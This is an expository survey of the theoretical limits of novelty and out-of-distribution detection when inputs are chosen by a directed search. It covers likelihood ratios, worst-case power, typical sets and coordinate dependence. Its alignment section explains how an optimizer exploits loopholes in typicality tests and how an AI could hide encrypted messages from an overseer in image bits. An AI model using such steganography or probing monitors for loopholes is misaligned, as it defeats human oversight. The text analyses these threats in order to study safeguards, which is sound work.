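# Theoretical limits on novelty and anomaly detection under directed optimization

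## Novelty scores and searches that target them

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles a body of normal data. Banks use it to hold unusual card payments, and factories use it to pull faulty goods off a line. In machine learning, it often screens the inputs to another system. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a lorry as one or the other unless a detector rejects it first. The task is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel framed OOD detection as deciding whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data.

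Theoretical work on anomaly detection studies what a detector can guarantee, which depends heavily on where the anomalies come from. A spammer rewrites a message until the filter lets it through, but nobody disguises a broken tablet, so a guarantee that holds for detecting broken tablets may be worthless against spammers.

### From a score to a detector

Normal data come from a probability distribution P, called the in-distribution. Anomalous inputs come from an out-distribution Q, which the designer usually does not know during training. A novelty score s gives each input x a number, which is higher for inputs less like normal data. Choosing a threshold t turns the score into a detector that rejects x if s(x) is above t and accepts it otherwise.

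As an invented example, take a camera over a packing line for tablets. Ten photographs of whole tablets score 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Five photographs of broken ones score 5, 7, 9, 9 and 10. The detector can go wrong by rejecting a whole tablet or by accepting a broken one. Its false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it rejects, and its power is the share of anomalous inputs that it rejects. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

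| Reject scores above | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 6 | 10% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 60% |

Neither rate depends on how common broken tablets are, but the chance that a rejected tablet is broken does. If 10 tablets in 1,000 are broken, a threshold of 6 rejects on average 8 broken tablets and 99 whole ones, so only about one rejected tablet in thirteen is broken. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the share of anomalies among incoming data as an unknown constant, since a designer without anomalous data cannot estimate it.

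Researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve of power against false-positive rate, to judge a score without choosing a threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores as more novel than a random normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tablets make 50 pairs of one broken and one whole. The broken tablet scores higher in 46 pairs and ties in one. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half, so the AUC is 46.5/50, or 0.93.

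Published figures can be misread because authors disagree about which class is "positive". *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) counts a flagged normal input as a false positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) instead treats normal images as the positives, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepts. A popular benchmark number, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, therefore has two meanings. It can be the share of normal inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of anomalies, or the share of anomalies that it accepts when it passes 95% of normal inputs. Some authors also reverse the score, so that normal data gets high values. The AUC stays the same if the labels and the score are both reversed.

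The support of a distribution is the region in which it can produce inputs. Suppose some tablets break on the underside. A photograph of one from above could also have come from a whole tablet, so the supports of P and Q overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that if Q puts any probability on the support of P, every detector has a non-zero chance of error, even if its designer knows P exactly. Overlap in the scores alone is a milder problem, because a better score could separate the inputs. A broken and a whole tablet may both score 5, for example, even though their photographs differ plainly.

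### Average and worst-case detection

Power and AUC measure how often, on average, a detector catches anomalies drawn from one fixed distribution Q. The best possible score by these measures is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), the density of x under Q divided by its density under P. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics that Paplhám and colleagues apply to OOD detection, shows that no other score has more power at any false-positive rate. In practice the designer doesn't know q and has to guess it or do without it, but q at least stays fixed.

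A directed search looks for inputs that the detector will accept and that serve the searcher's goal. The target set T contains the inputs that serve this goal and that the detector should reject. An accepted anomaly is a member of T that the detector accepts. The accepted region A contains all inputs with a score of at most t, and R is the set of inputs that the search can reach. The worst-case question is whether any input belongs to A, T and R at once.

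The answer depends only on whether such an input exists, not on how often it occurs. If even one exists, Q could be a source that produces only that input, and the detector's power against that source would be zero. If none exists, the power is 100% against every source that stays within T and R. For a fixed score and threshold, worst-case power is therefore either 0% or 100%.

A novelty score can have a high AUC on average and still fail against a source that searches for low-scoring anomalies. Suppose an advertiser has a million ways to word a message, all of which a spam filter should reject, and every normal message scores between 20 and 60. Of the wordings, 999,000 score above 60 and 1,000 score below 20. If the advertiser picks wordings at random, the filter's AUC is 0.999, and a threshold of 60 rejects 99.9% of the advertising and no normal mail. If the advertiser sends only wordings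 that score below 20, the AUC is 0 and the same threshold rejects none of them.

Suppose the advertiser can compute the score of every wording and sends only the thousand lowest. Every message gets through. On this mail the same score has an AUC of 0, far worse than guessing, and changing the threshold does not help, because a filter strict enough to stop these wordings would also reject all normal mail. An advertiser who cannot see the scores and tries wordings at random needs a thousand attempts on average to get one message through, so the number of attempts the advertiser can make also matters. When inputs are continuous, even an AUC of exactly 1 does not rule out accepted anomalies, because Q may produce them with probability zero.

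Conversely, a detector that rejects the whole target set at a false-positive rate of 5% has an AUC of at least 0.95 against any source within that set, because every normal input it accepts scores lower than every anomaly. But a detector that rejects every input also accepts no anomalies, so a worst-case claim means little without a false-positive rate.

### Conservative concepts

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, the worst-case question grew out of a plan to use typicality as a safeguard. Rohin Shah, in a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describes the general idea as detecting new situations and having the system do something known to be safe in them, such as deferring to a human. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) had applied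 a similar idea to the objects a system makes. Suppose a system studies 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make a screwdriver. Its classifier may draw a very simple boundary between the two groups, and a search for the cheapest object on the right side of that boundary may produce an extremely tiny screwdriver. The negative examples in training need to represent the negatives that come up in use, but optimization leads to the odd cases that nobody included. Taylor and colleagues therefore wanted "conservative" concepts, narrow enough to exclude odd cases but wide enough to allow a new screwdriver, and they named anomaly detection as a likely ingredient.

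Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives a numerical example in its article *Conservative concept boundary*. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, both "all odd numbers" and "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit the data, but only the wider rule includes −1. Narrow rules are attractive because designers need not foresee every danger. To teach a system by counterexample that burritos must not be poisonous, they would have to think of botulinum, then ricin, then radioactive iodine. A system that keeps to burritos closely resembling the harmless ones it has examined may avoid all three.

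The weakness, according to the same article, is that a powerful optimizer that has to pass a typicality test will exploit any loophole in what counts as typical, because it looks for the best item, by some other criterion, among everything the test accepts. That is a directed search with the typicality test as its detector, so good average performance offers little assurance. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees of "zero significant mistakes" after some initial period, and they regarded a solution as unsatisfactory if it relies on the system's inability to find a particular strategy. In a discussion on Arbital, one side doubted that the proposal needed separate work, arguing that if "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system that earns reward for burritos will learn it and use it anyway. The other side asked whether this presupposes a rating machine that nobody can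 tamper with and that catches poisons unknown to its builders. This reply seems right, and it also shows that the objection would change little, because the search would then target the rating machine and the same question would arise about what that machine accepts.

### What a guarantee has to specify

A designer who claims that a search will find no anomaly that the detector accepts has to say which anomalies are possible, what the search may change, and how much computation each side has.

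Zhang and colleagues prove that if the possible anomalies are unrestricted, every score, degenerate cases aside, does no better than guessing against some distributions of anomalies. A designer can restrict the anomalies by their source ("photographs of house numbers") or by a target set ("any message with a working link to the shop"). Restricting the source gives no protection against a search, because the searcher picks inputs after the detector is in place and need not imitate any earlier source. The target set must also exclude most of the support of P, the distribution of normal inputs, or the detector can reject the set only by rejecting normal inputs.

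How much of the accepted region a search can reach depends on what it can change. Jessica Taylor's post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* illustrates this with a factory that assembles burritos atom by atom but can build only some of the possible configurations, the feasible set. A system learns a distribution over burritos from examples, then samples from the feasible part of it. If the only feasible burritos contain harmful nanomachines, the system is certain to make one, however improbable such burritos were under the learned distribution. Taylor measures the danger in "bits of unnaturalness", the negative logarithm of the probability that a burrito from the learned distribution is feasible. If that probability is one in a million, the danger is about 20 bits. At k bits, restricting the distribution to the feasible set makes no burrito more than 2^k times as probable as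 before, so the expected harm grows by at most that factor. The bound weakens with repeated use because the bits add up over independent samples, so a hundred burritos at one bit each come to 100 bits.

The bound also takes the feasible set as given, but a searcher may be able to alter it. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a deliberately contrived example. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in all food, and the system has learned its idea of a burrito from these ingredients. It then makes burritos full of nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon-12, which brings the carbon ratio back to what the system learned and lowers the measured unnaturalness. Taylor objected that nanomachines would be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but answered that the learned distribution allows for burritos with metal in them. Whether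 the trick works depends on how finely the score's learned distribution distinguishes kinds of metal content, and on whether the search allows the system to add nanomachines.

Limited computing power can stop an overseer from detecting an anomaly even when the overseer is smarter than the system it checks. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that draws pictures of cats and an overseer that checks them for secret messages to a third party. In a picture without a message, the lowest-order bits are uniformly random. If the system encrypts a message with the third party's public key and hides the result in those bits, the overseer cannot feasibly distinguish the two kinds of picture without the private key. An overseer with unlimited computing power could work out the key and read the message. Limits on the searcher's computing power help the detector, because an anomaly that the detector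 would accept does no harm during the centuries it might take to find.

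## Why no score detects every kind of anomaly

Many detectors fail because their designers have too little normal data to learn P well. But even a designer who knew P exactly could not build a detector that works against every kind of anomaly, because Q would still be unknown.

### Testing one input against P

A detector tests the null hypothesis that the input x came from P against the alternative that it came from some other distribution Q. It flags x as an anomaly when it rejects the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this a goodness-of-fit test and usually run it on many observations at once. A detector that screens the inputs to a classifier has to decide about each one separately, so Zhang and colleagues treat OOD detection as a goodness-of-fit test on a sample of one.

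*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) discusses a disagreement between Bertrand and Borel about whether such a test can do without a stated alternative. Bertrand had asked whether stars that look close together from the earth form a real system. One can calculate how improbable the grouping would be by chance, but he doubted that tests of this kind give reliable results. Borel thought they could if the statistician chose a suitably remarkable feature of the data. Neyman and Pearson agreed with Bertrand that a test cannot settle a single case. However improbable a grouping is by chance, that alone is no evidence for another cause, and when the measured quantity is continuous, every exact value has probability zero. A test can still serve as a rule that keeps errors rare in the long run. The statistician can easily control the false-positive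 rate by making the rejected region small enough. But many regions share the same false-positive rate, and which of them catches the most anomalies depends on where the anomalies fall.

For a single known alternative Q, the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the best detector at a given false-positive rate rejects the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) compares novelty detection to investment, which helps explain why. The budget is the false-positive rate the designer can tolerate. Rejecting outcome i uses p_i of that budget, the share of normal inputs lost, and returns q_i, the share of anomalies caught. The designer should therefore reject outcomes in descending order of q_i/p_i until the budget runs out, rejecting the last one only some of the time if the remaining budget doesn't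 fully cover it. A designer who doesn't know Q can't calculate these ratios, and so can't tell which outcomes to reject first.

### Anomalies that leave the score unchanged

The obvious score for a designer who knows P is −log p(x), which is high for improbable inputs. Take four outcomes with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Under P | Under Q | Score −log₂ p | Likelihood ratio q/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
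| a | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.32 | 3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| d | 0.2 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |

Under both distributions, the score is 1.32 with probability 0.4 and 2.32 with probability 0.6. The detector therefore rejects the same share of normal inputs and anomalies at any threshold, and its AUC is 0.5. Yet the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is 0.4, since b has probability 0.2 under P and 0.6 under Q. A designer who knew Q would reject only b and catch 60% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 20%.

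Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues generalizes this. For any non-degenerate score, even one that uses full knowledge of P, there are distributions Q, different from P, against which the power equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. A score is non-degenerate if, with positive probability under P, its value does not determine which input produced it. In the table, for example, three inputs have a score of 2.32.

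The proof builds Q by moving probability between inputs that share a score. Within such a group, it multiplies the probabilities of a chosen subset by a number λ between 0 and 1, then rescales the group to its original total. With c and d as the subset and λ = ½, the four probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. As λ shrinks towards 0, they approach the values of Q in the table. The probability of each score value stays the same throughout, so a more elaborate rule than a threshold, such as rejecting both very high and very low scores, does no better.

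In high dimensions, many different distributions can produce the same distribution of scores, because the score reduces an image with thousands of pixel values to one number. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions. Each point from P has two independent standard normal coordinates, so −log p depends only on the distance from the centre. Flipping points from the upper left and lower right quadrants into the other two gives one out-distribution. Moving every point onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, while keeping its distance from the centre, gives another. Both leave the distribution of −log p unchanged, along with that of any typicality score that depends on x only through p(x). Such scores therefore do no better than guessing at telling either distribution from P, even though the first lies at a total variation distance of 0.5 from P and the second at 1, the maximum. The second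 distance is 1 because a point from P falls exactly on the diagonal with probability zero.

A designer could avoid the proposition's conclusion by giving every input its own score, for example by joining all the pixel values into one long number. Any change to P would then change the distribution of the score. This helps very little in practice, because the designer still has to decide which scores to reject without knowing Q.

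### The worst source for a given test

For any test, with or without ties, let r(x) be the probability that it rejects x, and let a be its false-positive rate, which is the average of r(x) under P. The smallest value of r cannot exceed this average, so if an opponent always sends an input where r is smallest, the test's power is at most a.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson analyse this as a game in which the designer picks r and an opponent who knows both P and r picks Q. If the opponent may pick any distribution, the designer's best strategy is to set r(x) = a for every input that P can produce. The detector then ignores the input and rejects at random with probability a, so it catches a share a of the anomalies. A deterministic detector does worse, since its guaranteed detection rate is zero unless it rejects everything. Random rejection helps only slightly against an opponent who can resend a rejected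 input, because at a false-positive rate of 5% about nineteen attempts in twenty succeed.

The region outside the support of P is the only one a designer can reject without causing false positives. A detector built with knowledge of P can therefore catch every anomaly there, but an opponent who can choose any input will choose one inside the support.

The worst source could be P itself or something very close to it, which nobody would call an anomaly. The natural remedy is to require a minimum distance between Q and P, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson show that the effect depends heavily on how distance is measured. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) averages log(p/q) over inputs from P. It becomes enormous when Q almost never produces something that P does produce, and an opponent who sends only one input meets that condition. Requiring D(P‖Q) to be large therefore does not restrict the opponent.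 The reverse divergence D(Q‖P) averages log(q/p) over inputs from Q. If the opponent sends only outcome i, it equals log(1/p_i), so requiring a minimum value prevents the opponent from sending only very common inputs.

Even that restriction may not help. In one of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's examples, P gives sixteen outcomes 5% each and a seventeenth 20%. The designer may reject 20% of normal inputs, and D(Q‖P) must be at least 3 bits. The opponent can't send only the common outcome, because that gives just 2.32 bits. But it can send one rare outcome about three-quarters of the time and the common one otherwise. If the designer spreads all the rejections evenly over the rare outcomes, the detector rejects each a quarter of the time and catches about 19% of this mixture, slightly less than the 20% that random rejection would catch. They computed the best strategy for this case, and it was again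 random rejection. Raising the minimum to 3.2 bits did not help. In simulations with 50 outcomes and a false-positive rate of 5%, deterministic and randomized detectors were both ineffective when the minimum was small. At larger minimums, randomized detectors missed far fewer anomalies than deterministic ones, but the difference faded as the minimum grew further.

### Overlap, and wrong models that do better

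A designer who learns Q as well as P can use the likelihood ratio but, by Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues, still makes errors if the supports overlap. A detector that rejects the region W has a false-positive rate of P(W) and misses a share 1 − Q(W) of anomalies. Since Q(W) − P(W) is at most the total variation distance between P and Q, the two error rates add up to at least 1 minus that distance. For the four outcomes above, the minimum total is 0.6, and rejecting b alone achieves it, with 20% false positives and 40% missed anomalies.

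The diagonal example shows that the proposition needs a qualification. Every point on the diagonal lies in the support of the bell curve, so the overlap is complete. But a detector that rejects exactly the points on the diagonal makes no errors, because a draw from P lands there with probability zero. Perfect detection is impossible when the total variation distance is below 1, and overlapping supports do not always imply a distance below 1.

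When normal and anomalous data overlap, a wrong model of P can detect anomalies better than the true one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best ranking of inputs follows q/p, whereas a density score ranks them by 1/p. A designer who mistakenly believes that the density of normal data is proportional to p/q will therefore rank inputs by q/p, which is optimal. In the four-outcome example, a designer who takes the probabilities to be 0.2, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35 ranks b as most novel, then a, then c and d, just as the likelihood ratio does. This raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.78. The error helps only against anomalies that happen to match it. If the anomalies instead have probabilities 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, the same wrong model has an AUC of 0.36, while the true one stays at 0.5. When q/p already ranks inputs as 1/p does, as it does if Q is uniform, no wrong model can do better than the true one.

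Zhang and colleagues produced the effect with images. They used a trained image generator as the source of normal data so that they would know P exactly. The generator was Glow, a network that can also compute the density it assigns to any image, and it had been trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second, smaller Glow on them for only 50 passes through the data. On fresh images from P, the copy averaged 3.67 bits per dimension and the true model averaged 3.45. This is the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so lower is better. The anomalies were photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset. Scoring by the true density gave an AUC of 0.96, and scoring by the poor copy gave 0.98. The copy assigned lower densities than the true model to both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for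 the faces. The result shows that the effect can occur with real networks, but a gain of 0.02 on one pair of sources is little evidence of how often it does.

Zhang and colleagues also use the argument about overlap to explain a well-known failure. Image generators trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, assign higher probability to the handwritten digits of MNIST than to clothing. Some researchers concluded that the digits are probable under P, the distribution of clothing pictures. Zhang and colleagues think it more plausible that the supports are separate, so that P would never produce a digit, and that the networks have learned P wrongly. They concede that nobody can test whether the supports are separate.

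Very small errors in a model's probabilities can be enough to make detection fail. Suppose normal inputs are drawn uniformly from a million outcomes (distribution P) and anomalies uniformly from 10,000 others (distribution Q). If a model moves slightly more than 1% of the probability from the normal outcomes to the anomalies, each anomaly gets a little more than one in a million and each normal outcome a little less. Every anomaly then scores as less novel than every normal input, so the AUC is 0. Yet the model's average negative log-likelihood on normal data, a standard measure of fit, is only about 0.01 worse than the ideal 13.8155.

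Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++, another image generator, on clothing pictures in two ways, five times each. Ordinary training gave an average AUC of 0.097 against digits. Training that also pushed down the probability of digits gave 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of clothing pictures fell only from −1550 to −1562. So the network can separate the two datasets while still modelling clothing well. But the second kind of training needed pictures of digits, so the designers had to know Q in advance.

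### Larger samples

More observations help when Q is fixed. An excess of outcome b would soon show up in a long run of inputs, even though a single b looks normal. But tests on many observations have a similar limit, which statisticians found long before the work on image generators. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, studied "omnibus" tests, which are meant for cases where nobody can say what the alternative looks like.

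Take the hypothesis that some measurements come from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The true distribution can depart from uniform in endlessly many independent directions. It can tilt towards 1, bulge in the middle, or have ripples that are coarse, fine or finer still. Let a be the false-positive rate and K the largest size of departure under consideration, in units that shrink with the square root of the sample size, so that a test designed for one particular direction keeps the same power as data accumulate. For each direction, take the greatest difference between the test's power and a for departures up to size K. Janssen proves that the squares of these differences, added over any set of mutually orthogonal directions, come to at most

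a(1 − a)(e^(K²) − 1).

With a = 5% and K = 2, the bound is about 2.55. A one-sided test built for a single direction has a power of about 64% at that size, which is 0.59 above the false-positive rate. The square of 0.59 is about 0.35, and 2.55 divided by 0.35 is just over seven, so no test can be that powerful in more than seven orthogonal directions. A test with 15% power could cover at most 254. Its power must be below 15% in the infinitely many remaining directions, and it is almost constant at 5% outside some finite-dimensional set of alternatives.

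The bound first applies to a model of the large-sample limit, and Janssen then constructs a family of distributions for which it holds at every sample size. More data lets the test detect smaller departures, but it doesn't widen the range of directions in which the test detects them well. The bound is weak for large departures because e^(K²) grows so fast, so it doesn't conflict with the fact that many omnibus tests detect any fixed alternative given enough data.

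Janssen says the results will not surprise statisticians, but he draws practical advice from them. Every test detects some departures from the expected distribution better than others, whether or not its user knows it. The popular Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the cumulative distribution of the data with the expected one, is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to shifts of the median. He advises users to find out which departures their software detects best and to choose a test according to the departures they expect. They can't avoid this choice by using a test that adapts to the data, because no adaptive goodness-of-fit test is superior overall (Janssen, 2003, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*).

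### What an assumption about the anomalies buys

Real anomalies are not arbitrary. Photographs of broken tablets do not reproduce the score distribution of photographs of whole ones, so a detector may catch nearly all of the broken tablets. Under Proposition 1, undetectable sources exist, but they may never occur in practice. The proposition does rule out any claim that a score detects anomalies in general. Because a detector's success depends on the anomalies as well as on the score, Zhang and colleagues ask that anyone analyzing a detector state which out-distributions it is meant to detect.

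The simplest such fact is that anomalies never fall in the support of P. The density p(x) is then zero for every anomaly and positive for normal inputs, so a designer who knows P exactly gets an AUC of 1 by using p(x) as the score, without knowing anything more about Q.

Where the supports overlap, unlabeled examples of Q can replace an assumption about its shape. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, suppose that the designer has a batch of incoming data in which an unknown share π consists of anomalies. Dividing the batch's density by p gives (1 − π) + π·q/p, which increases with q/p, so both ratios rank inputs identically. Suppose a tenth of a batch comes from the Q of the four-outcome example. The outcomes then have probabilities 0.4, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18 in the batch. Dividing these by their probabilities under P gives 1, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so b again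 has the highest ratio. The designer can therefore find the best detector for Q by comparing the batch with normal data, without identifying any anomalies. The method adapts to any Q, but it assumes that later anomalies will come from the same Q as those in the batch. That assumption fails when a searcher learns that the detector now rejects b and sends something else.

An assumption about what an attacker wants is more durable than one about which inputs they will send. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (2020) assumes, in its baseline case, that the designer knows the attacker's reward R for each accepted action. The best detector rejects an action with probability 1 − V/R, or never if R is below V, where V is the most that the attacker can expect to gain per attempt. Suppose a thief can make card payments of £100, £200 or £1,000, and that 80%,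 15% and 5% of normal payments have these sizes. With V set at £200, the bank accepts the two smaller sizes and rejects 80% of the £1,000 payments, which amounts to 4% of normal payments. The thief then expects at most £200 per attempt, whichever size they choose. If the bank instead rejected 4% of all payments at random, the thief could expect £960 per attempt by making £1,000 payments. The £200 limit holds even against a thief who knows the detector and picks the best response to it, because the designer has assumed nothing about which payments the thief will make.

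Designers who reject inputs with low density under P also assume, usually without saying so, that the anomaly density q is constant over the support of P. Blanchard and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that ranking inputs by q/p is optimal. If q is constant, ranking by 1/p gives the same order. If Q is far from uniform and still overlaps P substantially, low-density rejection can do arbitrarily badly. In an example of El-Yaniv and Nisenson, normal inputs take one of two values with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, anomalies take them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the designer may reject 10% of normal inputs. Rejecting the rare value half the time reaches this limit and catches 5% of anomalies, half as many as rejecting 10% of inputs at random. Rejecting the common value an eighth of the time also rejects 10% of normal inputs, but catches 11.25% of anomalies.

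## What a density or typicality score assumes

Nalisnick and others found in 2019 that image generators trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles give higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, much as other generators rate digits as more probable than clothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to badly learned models. The rival explanation is that house numbers have high density under P, in which case even a perfect model would fail.

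### High density without samples

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have very high density and still be too small for samples to land in. This is the usual explanation for how house numbers could have high density under P even though none ever turns up among CIFAR-10 images.

The standard example is an input with d independent attributes, each following a standard normal distribution. The negative log density is a constant plus half the sum of the squared attributes, so density is highest at the centre, where every attribute is zero. But the sum of squares has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). At d = 1,000, it nearly always falls between 860 and 1,140, while at the centre it is zero, 22 standard deviations below the mean. Samples therefore lie in a thin shell about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre and practically never come near it.

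The typical set makes this precise. Let H(P) be the entropy of P, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. The typical set contains the sequences of n independent draws x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy

|−(1/n) Σ log p(xⱼ) − H(P)| ≤ ε

for a small constant ε. As n grows, the probability that a sequence belongs to the set approaches 1. For standard normal draws, the condition says that the average of the squares lies within 2ε of 1, so the shell passes and the centre fails. A typicality score applies the idea to a single input by measuring how far −log p(x) lies from its average on training data. It rejects inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low.

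Zhang and colleagues object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If each digit in a sequence of 100 is 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is not typical, although it is the most probable of all, about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the sequence of 100 ones gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. There is at least as much reason to use this new set to define what is normal, but a detector that did so would accept the sequence of 100 ones and reject an ordinary-looking one. Members of the typical set are almost equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that property.

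A review by appliedAI TransferLab notes that, in a normal distribution, a small ball around the centre holds more probability than any piece of the shell with the same volume. The centre looks strange only to someone who compares inputs by their distance from it. That comparison may be sensible for some purposes, but choosing it is a decision about what should count as an anomaly.

A search can also satisfy a typicality score easily, because it only has to match one number. At d = 1000, an input with one attribute at 31.6 standard deviations and all the others at zero has a sum of squares of about 1000, so it scores as almost perfectly typical.

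### Misplaced probability

Typicality tests have nonetheless done well on image benchmarks, and some researchers take this as evidence for the typical-set account. Zhang and colleagues reply that estimation error would lead to the same success. If a network overestimates the likelihood of house-number images, their likelihood will be far from the average for training images, and a test that measures this distance will flag them. The benchmark results therefore don't show which explanation is correct.

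One reason to expect such errors is that maximum likelihood, the usual training method, penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to places where data occur, but only lightly for putting a little probability elsewhere. As in the earlier example with a million outcomes, that small amount can ruin detection if it falls in a small enough region. Smooth pictures such as house numbers may occupy such a region, because many more combinations of pixels produce a textured picture than a smooth one. Zhang and colleagues admit that this difference in volume is hard to confirm for real images.

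Their account also needs the supports to be separate. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap completely. This is correct, but it weakens the account only slightly. If the noise is faint compared with the distance between the two kinds of image, the density at a house number is positive but tiny, and a perfect model of pixel values would still give the house number a very high novelty score. The more serious objection concerns the choice of pixel values as coordinates.

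### Changing the coordinates

Density depends on how the designer describes the input. Suppose a continuous invertible function f translates each input x into new coordinates. The density at the translated point is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume near x. Where f pulls points apart, density falls, and where it pushes them together, density rises.

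Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides spread uniformly between 1 and 3 cm. If the designer records side length, every cube has the same probability density, so the score cannot rank them. If the designer records volume, the largest cubes have a ninth of the density of the smallest, and a detector that may reject 5% of normal cubes rejects those with sides above 2.9 cm. If the designer records the reciprocal of the side length, the same detector rejects cubes with sides below 1.1 cm. All three descriptions contain the same information, and the designer knows P perfectly in each case.

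Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can make almost any density uniform. The change replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. The transformed inputs fill a unit hypercube with density 1 everywhere. A density score then gives every input the same value, and so does a typicality score, because −log p(x) and its average are both zero.

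Le Lan and Dinh also show that a designer can choose the densities by changing coordinates. If p is positive throughout a convex region and s is any continuous function that stays above some positive number, there is a change of coordinates after which the density at each point x equals s(x). It stretches only the last coordinate, by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point. For example, lowering the density at a point from 4 to 0.1 requires stretching the last coordinate there by a factor of 40. Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could use this construction to manipulate a detector's results without modifying the learned model.

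A density score depends on the choice of coordinates even when the overall distribution is fixed. Many methods train a network to map non-anomalous data to a standard normal distribution, whose dense and sparse regions are known. But in two or more dimensions, for any two interior points, some change of coordinates swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first makes the distribution uniform. It then rotates a small region containing both points, by a half turn at the points and by less towards the edge, and finally undoes the first step. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution is unchanged but the two points have swapped places.

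Nobody scrambles images this way in practice, but cameras, compression and resizing all transform the data, usually for reasons unrelated to anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the danger with 15,625 generated pixels. Almost all are near-black, with colour values spread over a cube 10 units wide. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, each within a cube 1 unit wide. White is a thousand times rarer than black but occupies a thousandth of the volume, so the two have the same density, and a detector flags only the dark grey. A person looking at the pixels would pick out the white ones. This shows that density can differ from human judgement, though the dark grey pixels are the rarest, and an inspector looking for a faulty sensor might want to find them.

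The change-of-variables argument applies only to continuous inputs. Relabelling discrete outcomes doesn't change their probabilities, so the argument can't directly explain why PixelCNN++, which models discrete pixel values, also gave digits higher likelihood than clothing. Le Lan and Dinh answer that discrete data involve a similar choice, because someone has to decide which inputs count as the same outcome. For example, a language model's probabilities depend on how its designers split text into units.

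### Whether a detector should ignore its coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, the result of an anomaly detection method should not change under any continuous invertible change of coordinates. They argue by analogy with classification. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whether it is stored as a bitmap or a JPEG, and a classifier with unlimited data should learn the right rule from either. Whether an object is anomalous should likewise not depend on the file format. Density and typicality scores both violate this principle.

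According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle, and TransferLab agrees with the reviewers. It gives the example of scientists studying a particle whose state lies between 0 and 1. They know that all states are equally common except within one of n equal intervals, where particles are half as common, and they want to find that interval. Their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state. By comparing each particle with many others, they learn what fraction lies below it, which is its cumulative probability. These fractions are uniformly distributed no matter where the sparse interval lies, so the scientists cannot find it however much data they collect.

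If the scientists had an instrument that measured the state directly, a simple histogram would show the dip. But a method that obeys the principle has to return the same answer from the direct measurements as from the fractions, so it still couldn't find the interval. In one dimension, such a method amounts to a list of percentiles fixed in advance, such as the lowest and highest 2.5%, and the data determine only where those percentiles fall.

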